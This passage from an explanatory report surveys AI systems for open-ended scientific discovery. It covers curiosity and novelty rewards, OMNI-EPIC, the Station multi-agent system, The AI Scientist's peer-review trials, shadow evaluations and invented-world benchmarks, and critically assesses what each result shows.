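By this standard, a correct result may bring no understanding to anyone. Krenn and two physicists used an AI program to design gravitational wave detectors, which measure tiny stretches of space. The program found more than a dozen designs that should, in theory, be more sensitive than the ones people had developed over decades. The researchers could confirm this by calculation, but after half a year of analysis they still didn't understand why the designs worked. Number theorists have a similar problem with one of OpenAI's October manuscripts, on a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Dongryul Kim said that it simplifies his own work but that he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof, which is still unchecked.

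People can sometimes come to understand a result after a machine has found it. While Bloom was trying to follow Astra's disproof about sums, he rewrote it in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. Krenn's group built a program called Theseus that represents quantum experiments as simple graphs. When it solved a problem about entangling two-level particles, the physicists saw at once why the solution worked and extended it to particles with more levels.

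Whether the machine understands its own result is a separate question. Krenn and Champion suggest testing whether it can teach the idea to someone who then uses it in a new situation, and they propose building AI teachers for this purpose. They admit that the test can't be run on a large scale. Lean can't replace this test, because it checks that each step of a proof follows but can't measure whether anyone could predict the next one.

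Researchers can compute novelty in several ways. They can count the bits needed to describe a result with the current model, measure the distance between a new idea and known ones in a neural network's internal representation, or look for two concepts that no paper has linked. Krenn and Champion think these measures capture only a small part of what scientists mean by novelty, since a tiny change to a system can have large consequences and a great discovery may look obvious in hindsight.

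Measuring novelty also turns discovery back into optimising a known objective. In 2013, IBM's Chef Watson estimated how much a new dish differed from existing ones and how pleasant it would taste, then searched for dishes that scored well on both. Chefs judged many of the results novel and good. The method worked because IBM had a large database of what people find pleasant, but no such database exists for the usefulness of scientific concepts that nobody has thought of.

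Surprise has two standard measures. Shannon's surprisal is large when a result was improbable:

surprisal = −log₂ P(result)

Bayesian surprise is large when a result changes the observer's beliefs. For a list of hypotheses h, it is:

Bayesian surprise = Σ P(h after) × log₂ [P(h after) / P(h before)]

In the earlier example with two yeast genes, a result that had a 60 per cent chance raised the probability of gene A from 50 to 75 per cent. Its surprisal is 0.74 bits and its Bayesian surprise is 0.19 bits. A frame of 1,000 random black or white dots on the noisy television has a surprisal of 1,000 bits, but its Bayesian surprise is zero for a viewer who already knows that the dots are random. An artificial scientist that sought Bayesian surprise would therefore choose the yeast experiment over the television.

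Bayesian surprise still depends on the list of hypotheses. If a program had run Hubel and Wiesel's experiment with hypotheses only about the sizes and positions of spots, no result could have raised the probability that the cell responds to lines.

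## How a system could choose its own questions

To pose new questions, an agent would have to decide for itself what to form hypotheses about, which is a separate ability from working without help. AutoDNA can carry out thousands of steps by itself, but its users told it what to make and what to improve. A new student, by contrast, might notice that an enzyme slows down less in the cold than the textbook predicts, but still need help with all the pipetting. A system that completes longer and longer assignments alone is getting better at execution, but that isn't evidence that it can choose its own questions.

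Researchers have tried to derive questions from an agent's own learning, from the novelty of what it does, and from a model's judgement of what people find interesting.

### Rewarding error and rewarding improvement

An agent has intrinsic motivation if its reward depends on its own learning or surprise, and not on success at an assigned task. The simplest version rewards the agent for failing to predict what happens. If e is the size of its prediction error:

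prediction-error reward = e(now)

The main alternative rewards the fall in error over time:

learning progress = e(earlier) − e(now)

Suppose the agent in the pipetting laboratory predicts the result of every experiment before running it, and can repeat any of three experiments. The prediction errors below are invented averages, in percentage points, over ten earlier trials and over the ten latest.

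| Experiment | Earlier error | Latest error | Prediction-error reward | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where bubbles form in a shaken tube | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Enzyme activity near freezing | 14 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Enzyme activity at 37 °C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The first reward sends the agent to the bubbles, which form in different places every time, like the static on the noisy television. A reward for learning progress sends it to the cold enzyme. If the agent's error there later falls from 8 to 5 and then to 4, the reward drops to 3 and then to 1, and the agent moves on.

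Learning progress is harder to measure than error. If the error on a single bubble trial typically varies by 6 points, the difference between two ten-trial averages varies by about 2.7 points by chance, so the bubbles may look learnable for a while.

A more serious problem for science is that some questions yield nothing for a long time. For a month, Hubel and Wiesel's nerve cells did not respond to the spots of light. An agent could have predicted that result almost perfectly and would have learned nothing more from it, so either reward would probably have led it to another question before anyone inserted the glass slide.

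### Curiosity as progress in compression

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) bases a general theory of curiosity on learning progress. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1990 programs rewarded prediction error, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor improves wherever its error is high. In 1991 he rewarded improvement instead, and added a second model that learned to predict how much the predictor would change. Noise produced large errors but little lasting change in the predictor, and the second model could learn this.

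The theory treats an explanation as a way to describe data in fewer bits. An agent stores everything it has observed, keeps looking for shorter descriptions, and earns a reward for each bit saved:

reward = bits needed before − bits needed after

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 growth measurements that take 12 bits each, or 120,000 bits in all. The agent finds a rule that takes 1,000 bits to write down, and with it each measurement needs only 9 bits. The total falls to 91,000 bits, so the reward is 29,000.

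Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer if the observer can describe it briefly, and interesting while the description is still getting shorter:

interestingness ∝ dB/dt

Here B is the beauty of the data for that observer at time t. A dark room is therefore as boring as static, because the description of what a camera records there cannot be shortened further. A discovery is an unusually large reduction in the length of the description. Newton's law of gravity is short to write down and shortens the description of every falling apple, and general relativity removed more bits by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions.

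Another of Schmidhuber's designs, from 1997, comes closer to posing questions. Two programs propose experiments, which are themselves small programs, and bet on the results. If they bet on opposite results, the computer runs the experiment and the winner takes the loser's stake. Each program can therefore gain by finding an experiment whose result it can predict and the other can't.

Schmidhuber's theory gives a plausible reason to pursue some questions and drop others. But like Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, it doesn't require a result to be new to science or important. An agent could get a large reward for rediscovering an old law or for finding an unimportant pattern, such as one in the dust on the laboratory floor. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks. That may be true on average, but it doesn't determine which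 explanation to look for first.

What counts as noise also depends on the learner. The digits of π look random under any simple statistical test, although a short program can generate them. An agent limited to statistics would give up on π as it gave up on the bubbles. It could likewise abandon a scientific subject because its methods were too weak to find the pattern.

### Robots that follow their own learning

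Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his colleagues used learning progress to guide a robot in what they called the playground experiment. As *Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026) explains, the robot's program had two loops. The lower loop interacted with the surroundings and updated its predictions. The upper loop tracked how fast those predictions were improving, calculated the reward and selected the next activity. The selection was partly random, so the robot favoured activities with fast progress but could still return to others. This gives a robot some chance of discovering that an activity it once couldn't learn has become learnable.

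The robot chose what to practise from the movements and objects that people had made available. Later researchers built "autotelic" agents, which generate their own goals and practise reaching them. For example, an agent might set itself the goal of moving a ball to a particular spot and earn rewards for getting better at it.

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) measured how much a curiosity reward helps robots learn. Robots without the reward succeeded 80.8 per cent of the time after 120,000 rounds of training, twice as many rounds as robots with the full reward had. Curiosity substantially reduced the training needed, but the researchers had set the tasks, such as "watch", "be near" and "push forward".

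*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares computed rewards with the behaviour of fruit flies and notes that a drive to understand or predict the world is not always the best explanation for exploration. It also covers entropy rewards, which favour visiting as wide a range of situations as possible, whether or not the agent learns to predict them.

### Novelty search

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) rewarded only new behaviour, to avoid what they call deception, where following a score leads a search away from the solution. For example, a Chinese finger trap tightens when somebody pulls their fingers apart. To escape, they must first push them together, which looks like a step backwards.

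Novelty search compares what a new candidate does with what earlier candidates did:

novelty(x) = average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours

The neighbours come from the current population and an archive of past behaviours that were highly novel when they appeared. In the maze experiment, a behaviour was the place where a simulated robot stopped, and the distance was the squared distance between two such places. If k is 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours has a novelty of (1 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 3. One that stops 10, 11 and 12 units away has a novelty of about 122, so it is much more likely to have offspring.

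A small neural network steered each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks. In the ordinary version, robots scored higher the closer they finished to the goal. The mazes had dead ends near the goal, where a robot could score well and still be stuck. Lehman and Stanley compared the ordinary version with novelty search and random selection, using the same algorithm each time.

| Maze | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Rewarding novelty | Random selection |
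|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal was no better than choosing at random. Novelty search nearly always succeeded, because once the population had filled the dead ends, a robot could do something new only by going elsewhere. Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with 56,000 when rewarding closeness. Novelty search also produced simulated two-legged robots that walked significantly further than those evolved to walk far.

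Lehman and Stanley later applied this lesson to invention in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) reports a talk in which Roberta Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind, took up their argument. She quoted the book's claim that "no prerequisite to any major invention was invented with that invention in mind". Somebody who wanted a personal computer in the 1800s would have needed the vacuum tube, which engineers invented to amplify radio signals, rather than a larger abacus.

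That claim is too strong. The Wright brothers built a wind tunnel and a light engine because they wanted to fly. Not every objective is deceptive, either. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 tried directly to lower the cost per gram and found a cheaper recipe, because small improvements led to larger ones. The maze results show that a sensible-looking score can be useless, but they can't show how often scientific goals are deceptive, because Lehman and Stanley designed those mazes to be deceptive.

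The last row of the table shows the main objection. With two of the maze's outer walls removed, a robot could wander into endless empty space, where every stopping place was new but taught it nothing about the maze. Laboratory experiments can also be new without being informative, such as measuring an enzyme at 4.01 °C and then at 4.02 °C. Eight ingredients at ten concentrations each make 100 million recipes, and testing them all at the rate of GPT-5's work with Ginkgo would take about 1,700 years.

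Lehman and Stanley reply that most real problems restrict the possible behaviours. A robot's body and the laws of physics limit what it can do, and their algorithm starts with small networks, so it tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones. Novelty search still worked when they described each robot's route with 400 numbers instead of two. However, it solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs when they described a robot by its distance from the goal, which treats robots in opposite corners as alike if they are equally far away. The method therefore depends on somebody choosing a good description of behaviour. The stopping place is an obvious choice for a robot in a maze, but nobody has an equally obvious description for scientific ideas.

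Stanley and his colleagues later developed quality-diversity algorithms, which look for good solutions of many different kinds. In an example from Thomas Sheppard, who now works with Stanley, ordinary optimisation finds the best-reviewed restaurant in San Francisco, while quality-diversity finds the best one at each price in each neighbourhood. This keeps the search from spending all its time on useless variations, but it again requires a score, as well as a list of the kinds of solution that matter.

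### A model that judges what is interesting

Learning progress has a similar weakness, because an agent can keep learning new tasks even when almost none of them are worth learning. For example, it can learn to kick a ball into a goal from one position, then from a centimetre to the left, and so on without end.

OMNI, a system from Clune's group, asked a foundation model which learnable tasks people would find worthwhile. The idea is that people have written so much about what interests and bores them that a model trained on their writing has picked up their standards. OMNI could only choose from a narrow range of tasks, so Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had a language model write new ones:

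1. The model reads descriptions of several similar tasks from an archive, including ones that agents failed to learn.
2. It proposes a new task that should be both interesting and learnable.
3. It writes the code for the simulated world, the reward and a test of success.
4. A second judgement compares the task with its closest relatives in the archive and discards it if it is uninteresting.
5. An agent trains on the task, starting from a policy that solved a similar one.
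6. The task joins the archive as a success or, after several attempts at a simpler version, as a failure.

In the most detailed of five short runs, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected 1. The failures influenced later tasks. For example, after an agent could not push a box across a moving platform, later tasks with platforms did not involve pushing. Some successes may not be genuine, because the program's verdicts agreed with those of 50 human participants only 72.7 per cent of the time.

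A longer run of 200 rounds produced much more varied tasks, with levers, buttons and moving obstacles that weren't in the three examples it started with. But to save computation, Faldor and colleagues didn't train any agents in that run and assumed that agents would succeed at every task, so it doesn't show whether an agent could learn them.

They also removed the judge and the request for interesting tasks, and the variety of tasks fell significantly. This is useful evidence for the idea, although they ran each version only three times. The full system also solved more tasks that a foundation model rated as interesting, but this result is less informative because the system had used the same kind of judge to pick its tasks.

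A related system called IGE lets a model pick which situations in a game are promising enough to return to. According to Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?*, IGE won 22 of 25 games in a coin-collecting test, while the competing methods won none. This suggests that a model's judgments about what is interesting can guide a search well when the goal is already known.

### Whether past taste rejects new ideas

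The judge has learned what people found interesting in the past, which is a problem for new science because work that changes a field may look pointless or mistaken by earlier standards. Sheppard recalls an internship at a company that made synthetic diamonds, where he was supposed to throw out any batch that looked poor. One batch was so odd that he kept analysing it, and the discarded samples turned out to be the ones the company needed. The rule he broke concerned quality rather than interest, but a model of interest could make the same error much faster.

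Defenders can answer that the judge only has to remove trivial ideas, not recognise great ones, and experiments can sort out the rest. Suppose a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposed experiments contains 900 that are trivial, 98 that are reasonable and 2 that are strange but important. If the judge keeps 5 per cent of the trivial proposals and 90 per cent of the reasonable ones, it keeps about 133 from those two groups.

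If the judge also keeps half of the strange, important ideas, about one in 134 of the surviving proposals is important, compared with one in 500 before. A laboratory that can run only 100 experiments is then much better off, even though the judge has rejected one of the two important ideas. If the judge misclassifies strange ideas as trivial and keeps only 5 per cent of them, only about one in 1,300 of the surviving proposals is important, and the laboratory would do better to choose at random from all the original proposals. The judge helps as long as it keeps a larger share of the strange, important ideas than of proposals in general, about 13 per cent in this example.

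The reply therefore depends on whether a model can tell strange proposals from trivial ones, which the tests of OMNI-EPIC didn't measure. Faldor and colleagues suggest that the judge might generalise well beyond human data as the archive of discoveries grows, but leave this to future research. A laboratory could limit the damage from the judge's mistakes by letting a small random share of proposals bypass it.

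Another remedy would be to train the judge on how ideas turned out instead of what people thought of them. But rewards such as research impact arrive late and are noisy, as shash42 points out in *Scientific discovery as a training environment for Superintelligence*. In her talk, Raileanu likewise identified the lack of a good reward signal as the main obstacle. Air Street Press describes the language-model judge as her stopgap, and concludes that researchers have good search algorithms but still can't reward novelty, taste or a promising dead end.

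### Lila's open-endedness team

Stanley is now trying these ideas alongside working laboratories at Lila Sciences, an American company that wants AI systems to carry out the whole scientific method. He joined in 2025 and built a team there that includes Lehman. He told Tech Brew (2025) that Lila puts open-endedness at the centre of its work and combines it with the chance "to test it against the real world".

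Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), a company profile from September, describes a team of nine who work with the scientists running Lila's automated laboratories. Their projects include mRNA medicines and quantum dots, tiny crystals used in electronics. One member, Joel Simon, is designing software that records a language model's earlier suggestions and asks for ideas that differ from them. His teammate David D'Ambrosio says that real applications expose assumptions that hold only in toy problems. This is a good reason to have such a team work with a laboratory, since novelty search and OMNI-EPIC produced their results in simulators.

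The profile contains no experimental results from the team. It says the team planned to release papers in the autumn of 2026, along with a white paper on generating ideas, judging how interesting they are, studying how models represent them, and running an endless cycle of hypotheses and experiments. Lila Sciences' job advertisement *Machine Learning Scientist, Open-Endedness (Level Flexible)* states the aim of building systems that go beyond solving the problems people pose. Sheppard thinks that "true transformative creativity" probably needs another breakthrough.

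A convincing test would compare the team's methods with ordinary optimisation in the same laboratory, using the same number of experiments. Scientists who didn't know which method had produced which finding could then judge how many of each method's findings were worth following up.

Even in Lila's plans, people would set priorities, allocate resources and check that the system's ideas make sense. The system might still choose its own questions within those limits, as human scientists do within budgets and priorities that somebody else has set.

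### When a goal is the agent's own

In all these systems, a person wrote the rule that produces the goals, whether by rewarding learning progress, measuring novelty by stopping places, or asking a model for interesting tasks. That alone does not mean the systems are only following their designers' goals indirectly. Evolution shaped human curiosity, but we still think Hubel and Wiesel chose their own questions.

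It is more helpful to ask how much the rule settles in advance. A thermostat's rule settles everything, and the instruction to lower the cost of a protein settles what counts as success. The formula for learning progress leaves the subject open, so two agents with the same formula but different experience could end up studying different things. An agent would be even more self-directed if it could revise the rule, for example by concluding that shorter descriptions of growth curves are not worth having. OMNI-EPIC can't do this, because its instructions for judging interest stay the same however many tasks it collects.

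"Self-directed" is a useful label if it predicts what a system will do, and researchers can test this without deciding whether the system really wants anything. In the Chalmers yeast experiment, the control compound alanine unexpectedly almost cancelled the harm done by formic acid. Researchers could give those results to one copy of an agent, and give a second copy the same results with an ordinary value for alanine. Both copies would get the same instructions, with no mention of alanine. If the first copy usually investigates alanine and the second does not, the question came from the evidence. If both propose the same experiment, the question probably came from the instructions or from pre-training.

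The researchers could then give the agent an assigned score to improve, so that any plates it used to study the anomaly would be unavailable for that task, and count how many it diverts. They should also check whether it stops when a simple test traces the effect to a contaminated bottle, because an agent that pursued every odd well would be self-directed but not useful to a laboratory.

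## Tests of AI research without a score to optimise

A research task is open-ended if there is no objective measure of an agent's progress or the value of its result. Nobody can write a verifier for such a task like the one FunSearch used for cap sets, so researchers have to judge the work in other ways.

| Test | Who or what judges the work | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
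| Rediscovery | A list of findings from a paper the agent hasn't seen | The agent can reach results that people thought worth publishing | Whether it remembered them, and whether its other ideas are any good |
| Blind peer review | Reviewers who don't know which papers an AI system wrote | The paper satisfies people in the field | Whether it is correct, and how many attempts failed |
| Shadow evaluation | The authors of an unpublished paper on the same question | Well-informed experts see real progress | How they would have judged it without knowing an AI system wrote it |
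| Invented world | Rules that the makers wrote and hid | The agent can infer laws from its own experiments | Whether it can tell which laws are worth finding |
| Evidence check | A fixed list of standards, such as the use of controls | The agent supports its claims properly | Whether the claims matter |

### Training a model only on the past

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the most ambitious rediscovery test. In his "Einstein Test", as Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports, researchers would train a model only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would regard a model that passed as artificial general intelligence. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* quotes him asking whether a system could invent Go, not just play it, and saying that existing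 systems were still far from that kind of invention. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has suggested a modern equivalent, in which researchers would test a model on a recent discovery it shouldn't know about and see whether it starts to ask the right questions.

Hassabis's test is appealing because the answer wouldn't be in the model's training data. But the test would be hard to run and to interpret. People had published far less text by 1911 than modern models train on, so a model might fail because it had too little training data. Digital copies of old books often include modern introductions, and one paragraph about curved spacetime could spoil the experiment.

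The cutoff date matters too. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small region. A model trained on this work would start with the insight that led him to the final theory, while a model with a 1904 cutoff would have to find that insight itself. The wording of the question could also help the model, because asking for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity gives it the problem that Einstein set himself. And if the model proposed 1,000 theories, including general relativity, somebody would still have to recognise the right one.

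### Station

Researchers can run a smaller rediscovery test without training a new model by hiding a recent paper from existing models and turning off their internet access. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) did this with three papers that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had selected for oral presentation.

The Station system imitates a research community. Each run begins with six agents: three running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. A run lasts 300 ticks. In each tick, every agent receives a message about its surroundings and sends one response. An agent can tell a coding assistant to run an experiment, write to other agents, or submit a paper to an archive, where a reviewer agent decides whether to accept it. Later agents can read the archive and build on it. An agent stays for at most 150 ticks, after which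 a successor running on the same model can inherit its private notes.

Du and Chung added two mechanisms for tasks without a score. The first is a Supervisor, an agent that gives up its own research to oversee the others. They must send the Supervisor a research proposal and commit to it for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor refuses nearly every request to change direction sooner, and it isn't allowed to suggest directions itself. The second is Meta Reflection, which requires each agent to review its own work every 50 ticks in the role of an outside human expert. GPT-5.5 writes these reviews even for agents that run on other models.

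At the end of a run, a further agent combines the results into a report of about 8,000 words. Before the first run, Du and Chung had divided each source paper's main findings into 10 to 12 smaller ones. A finding counted as recovered if the report stated something substantively similar and gave evidence for it:

recovery rate = findings stated and supported / findings on the list

GPT-5.5 marked each report three times. As a check, an author of one source paper marked six reports without knowing which system had produced them, and agreed with GPT-5.5's majority mark in 64 of 66 cases.

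| Subject of the source paper | Findings on the list | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a game-playing agent | 11 | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Structure in a language model's outputs | 12 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 10 | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Each figure is an average over three runs. Codex Multiagent-v2 is an OpenAI system in which one agent delegates work to others. AI Scientist-v2 searches through a branching tree of experiments. The ranges cover three versions of it that ran on different models.

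Du and Chung gave the other systems at least as much experiment time as Station. Station wrote about twice as much text as Codex, but this doesn't explain its lead. It had already recovered 61.2 per cent of the findings after 100 ticks, when it had written roughly as much as Codex, and the remaining 200 ticks added very little.

Station did best on findings that come early in an investigation. In the planning task, the game-playing agent pushes boxes onto targets. Station recovered 99 per cent of the findings about probes, which are small models that detect concepts in the agent's internal activity, such as where a box will go. It recovered only about 60 per cent of those about altering that activity to change the agent's plan, and missed the finding that the agent plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In the second task, it recovered every finding about the basic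 structure of the outputs but only 18.5 per cent of those about using that structure to make predictions.

Du and Chung then repeated the planning task without the Supervisor and Meta Reflection. The recovery rate fell from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent, and the average research project shortened from 67.0 to 55.5 ticks. This suggests that the mechanisms help, although the comparison covers only three runs of one task and doesn't test them separately. Station without them still recovered about three times as many findings as the best of the other systems, so they account for less than a third of its lead.

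After 71.7 per cent of the 92 Meta Reflections, agents ran experiments that deepened or validated their existing work. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they run such experiments at other times. One example is more persuasive. A research agent had been studying how the game-playing agent keeps track of fixed walls and corridors, which has little to do with planning. It recognised this problem during a reflection and then applied the same analysis to the boxes.

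### What the recovery rate measures

Station's agents chose their own lines of research within main questions set by people. In the planning task, they had to find out whether a game-playing agent forms internal plans and how those plans guide its behaviour, a wording that suggests such plans exist. Du and Chung also supplied the trained game-playing agent. Station did worst on the task that left the most to its agents, which had to train the recurrent networks themselves before studying them.

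The models may have seen some of the source papers during training. Their knowledge cutoffs range from January 2025 to January 2026, and the planning paper, the oldest of the three, came out in April 2025. Station scored highest on that paper, as one would expect if the models remembered it, but the other systems ran on the same or similar models and recovered very little of it. Du and Chung also report that asking the models directly didn't produce most of the findings, and that a remembered finding earned credit only if the report included experimental evidence. Memory could still have helped an agent decide what to investigate.

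Chung also co-wrote the planning paper, and Du and Chung do not say which of its authors marked the six reports. They reduced the risk of bias by fixing the list of findings before the first run and publishing all the reports. But they still had to decide what counted as a main finding, and another researcher might have chosen differently.

The recovery rate also excludes anything that isn't on the list, so a system could score zero even if it made a better discovery than the one in the paper.

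### New findings that matched human papers

Du and Chung looked for such discoveries by giving Station two questions without a source paper. They ran Station once on each question and searched the results for promising findings. One question was about subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's preference, such as a preference for cats, by training on number sequences the teacher generated.

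The students learned through LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank limits the addition's complexity. Station's agents found that the preference passed on best at middling ranks. Human researchers reported the same pattern in a paper that came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the agents probably found it independently. But Du and Chung cite a later post reporting that the pattern disappears when researchers adjust the learning rate (the size of each training step) for each rank and use enough data.

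The agents and the human researchers may therefore have mistaken an effect of the training settings for an effect of rank. Any test that compares an agent's results with a published paper has this weakness, because it rewards agreement with the paper even when the paper is wrong.

The agents also found that a student can acquire the preference at a high rank if training changes only its early layers. Du and Chung confirmed this with five animals and believe the finding is new. At rank 128, for example, a student chose eagles 2.8 per cent of the time when training changed all its layers, but 64.8 per cent when it changed only the first 14. This result may have the same weakness as the first finding, because training fewer layers could compensate for an unsuitable learning rate. Du and Chung accept that nobody yet knows how these settings interact.

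The other question was about models that answer questions about images but sometimes describe things that aren't in them. The agents halved the output of certain components in one model's last two layers, which increased its correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40, a gain of 17.5 percentage points. When Du and Chung tested the change on 1,000 other examples, the same model gained only 0.8 points, although another gained 12.7. The change seems to help, but the agents' small test greatly overestimated its effect on the model they studied.

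Other developers have reported open-ended discoveries. Kosmos combines literature searches and data analysis through a shared store of knowledge, and its developers report both rediscoveries and new findings. Developers who extended Google's Co-Scientist report an autonomous discovery in a computational application. Both systems are closed-source, as Du and Chung note, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work or see how many earlier attempts failed.

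### The AI Scientist and blind peer review

Scientists normally judge new work through peer review, so some developers have submitted AI-written papers to it. The best-known case is The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI and several universities. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, whose authors include Clune, describe how it works in four phases:

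1. It proposes research ideas within a field that a person has chosen, and discards any that are too close to existing papers.
2. It writes code, runs experiments and analyses the results.
3. It writes a paper with figures and citations.
4. An automated reviewer scores the paper.

With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of its AI-generated papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on deep learning ideas that had failed. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones. One scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. The organisers said they would probably have accepted it if the team hadn't agreed in advance to withdraw it. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance.

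The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. Lu and colleagues reviewed the three papers themselves and concluded that one was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference. They had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, checking that the ideas suited the workshop and the code worked, though they didn't edit the papers. The result shows the system can produce an acceptable workshop paper, but not how often it does.

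Another company, Intology, reports that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at the main ACL conference in 2025. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, consider any such acceptance weak evidence. In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

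Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each weak paper has a 20 per cent chance of acceptance, then:

chance of at least one acceptance = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

The chance is 49 per cent with three papers and 89 per cent with ten. Lu and colleagues disclosed all three submissions and used no other venue, so this criticism applies only to their selection of outputs.

The automated reviewer is too lenient, and an AI system that relied on it would let through a lot of poor work. Lu and colleagues measured its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of accepted papers that it accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. On papers from 2025, after its model's knowledge cutoff, it scored 66 per cent, the same as human reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment. But it accepted 52 per cent of the papers that the conference had rejected, while the human reviewers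 wrongly accepted 17 per cent and were much more likely to turn down good papers.

Outsiders have also criticised the system's judgement. Du and Chung cite an evaluation by Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart as evidence that such systems assess novelty unreliably. Lu and colleagues themselves list naive ideas, faulty experiments and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures.

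### Review by people who had studied the question

Kirgis and colleagues tried a more demanding kind of review, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents a central question from each of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the agents' work. The agents couldn't have read the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

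One question was whether researchers can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to warn that a foundation model for tables of data is becoming less accurate on new cases, before anyone knows the right answers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing time for experiments and full internet access.

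The agents reviewed the literature and did all the engineering for the experiments, running hundreds of them and repairing machines that crashed. This surprised the study's collaborators, most of whom had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early attempts, but rejected both papers. They gave the paper on personality traits a score of 2 out of 6 and the paper on the alarm a score of 1.

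In both cases, the agent gave up its most ambitious ideas within ten hours. The agent working on the alarm tried and rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal signals couldn't produce a better alarm than methods that don't use them. The agent still had 110 hours left. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called drawing this general conclusion from a few failed signals "a huge leap". The paper also proposed an alarm based only on the model's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, this alarm scored 0.76 with artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 with real ones.

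The agents had plenty of warning that their papers were weak. They sent drafts to several AI reviewers, and the reviewer built into their software never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of their model budgets unspent.

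Kirgis and colleagues gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software to check whether the model or its software had caused the poor results. This agent did better in that it found a real dataset, but it used up its whole budget in just over two days, tested its ideas on too little data and contributed nothing new.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the team's leading members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Still, the reviewers' objections are specific, and the AI reviewer made many of the same ones, though it had no paper of its own to defend.

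These rejections conflict less with Station's results than they may seem to. Station earned credit for each finding on a list, while a conference reviewer judges the whole paper. A Station report might recover three quarters of the listed findings and still be rejected for missing the explanation that connects them. The tasks also differed. Most of Station's findings came from analysing a trained model that people had supplied, whereas Kirgis and colleagues asked for a new method.

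### Discovering the laws of an invented world

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, tests agents on newly invented laws, which they can't have memorised. It uses five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, each with about five rules that differ from those on Earth. Rowstron and Chadha have kept the details secret so that future models can't train on them.

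The AI system Albert explores a world through three to six simulated instruments. After a first look around, it repeats a cycle in which one agent proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test and a third runs the experiment. It stops when it concludes that it has found all the world's rules, or after 24 hours.

GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two in chemistry. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither model found more than three of the five. These results are strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat or slightly adapt laws they have read about. They are better evidence than AdA's experiments in XLand, because AdA had trained on billions of tasks of the same kind.

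The scoring was generous, though. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run, so a model that found one, two and four rules would score four. They also didn't subtract points for false rules, so a model that found three rules could get the same score whether it made up two more or reported that it hadn't found the rest.

In invented worlds, an agent also doesn't have to decide what matters. Albert starts from the premise that there are rules to find, and every rule counts equally. In a real laboratory, an agent might make a correct but unimportant discovery, such as how the colour of a tube's cap affects a sensor.

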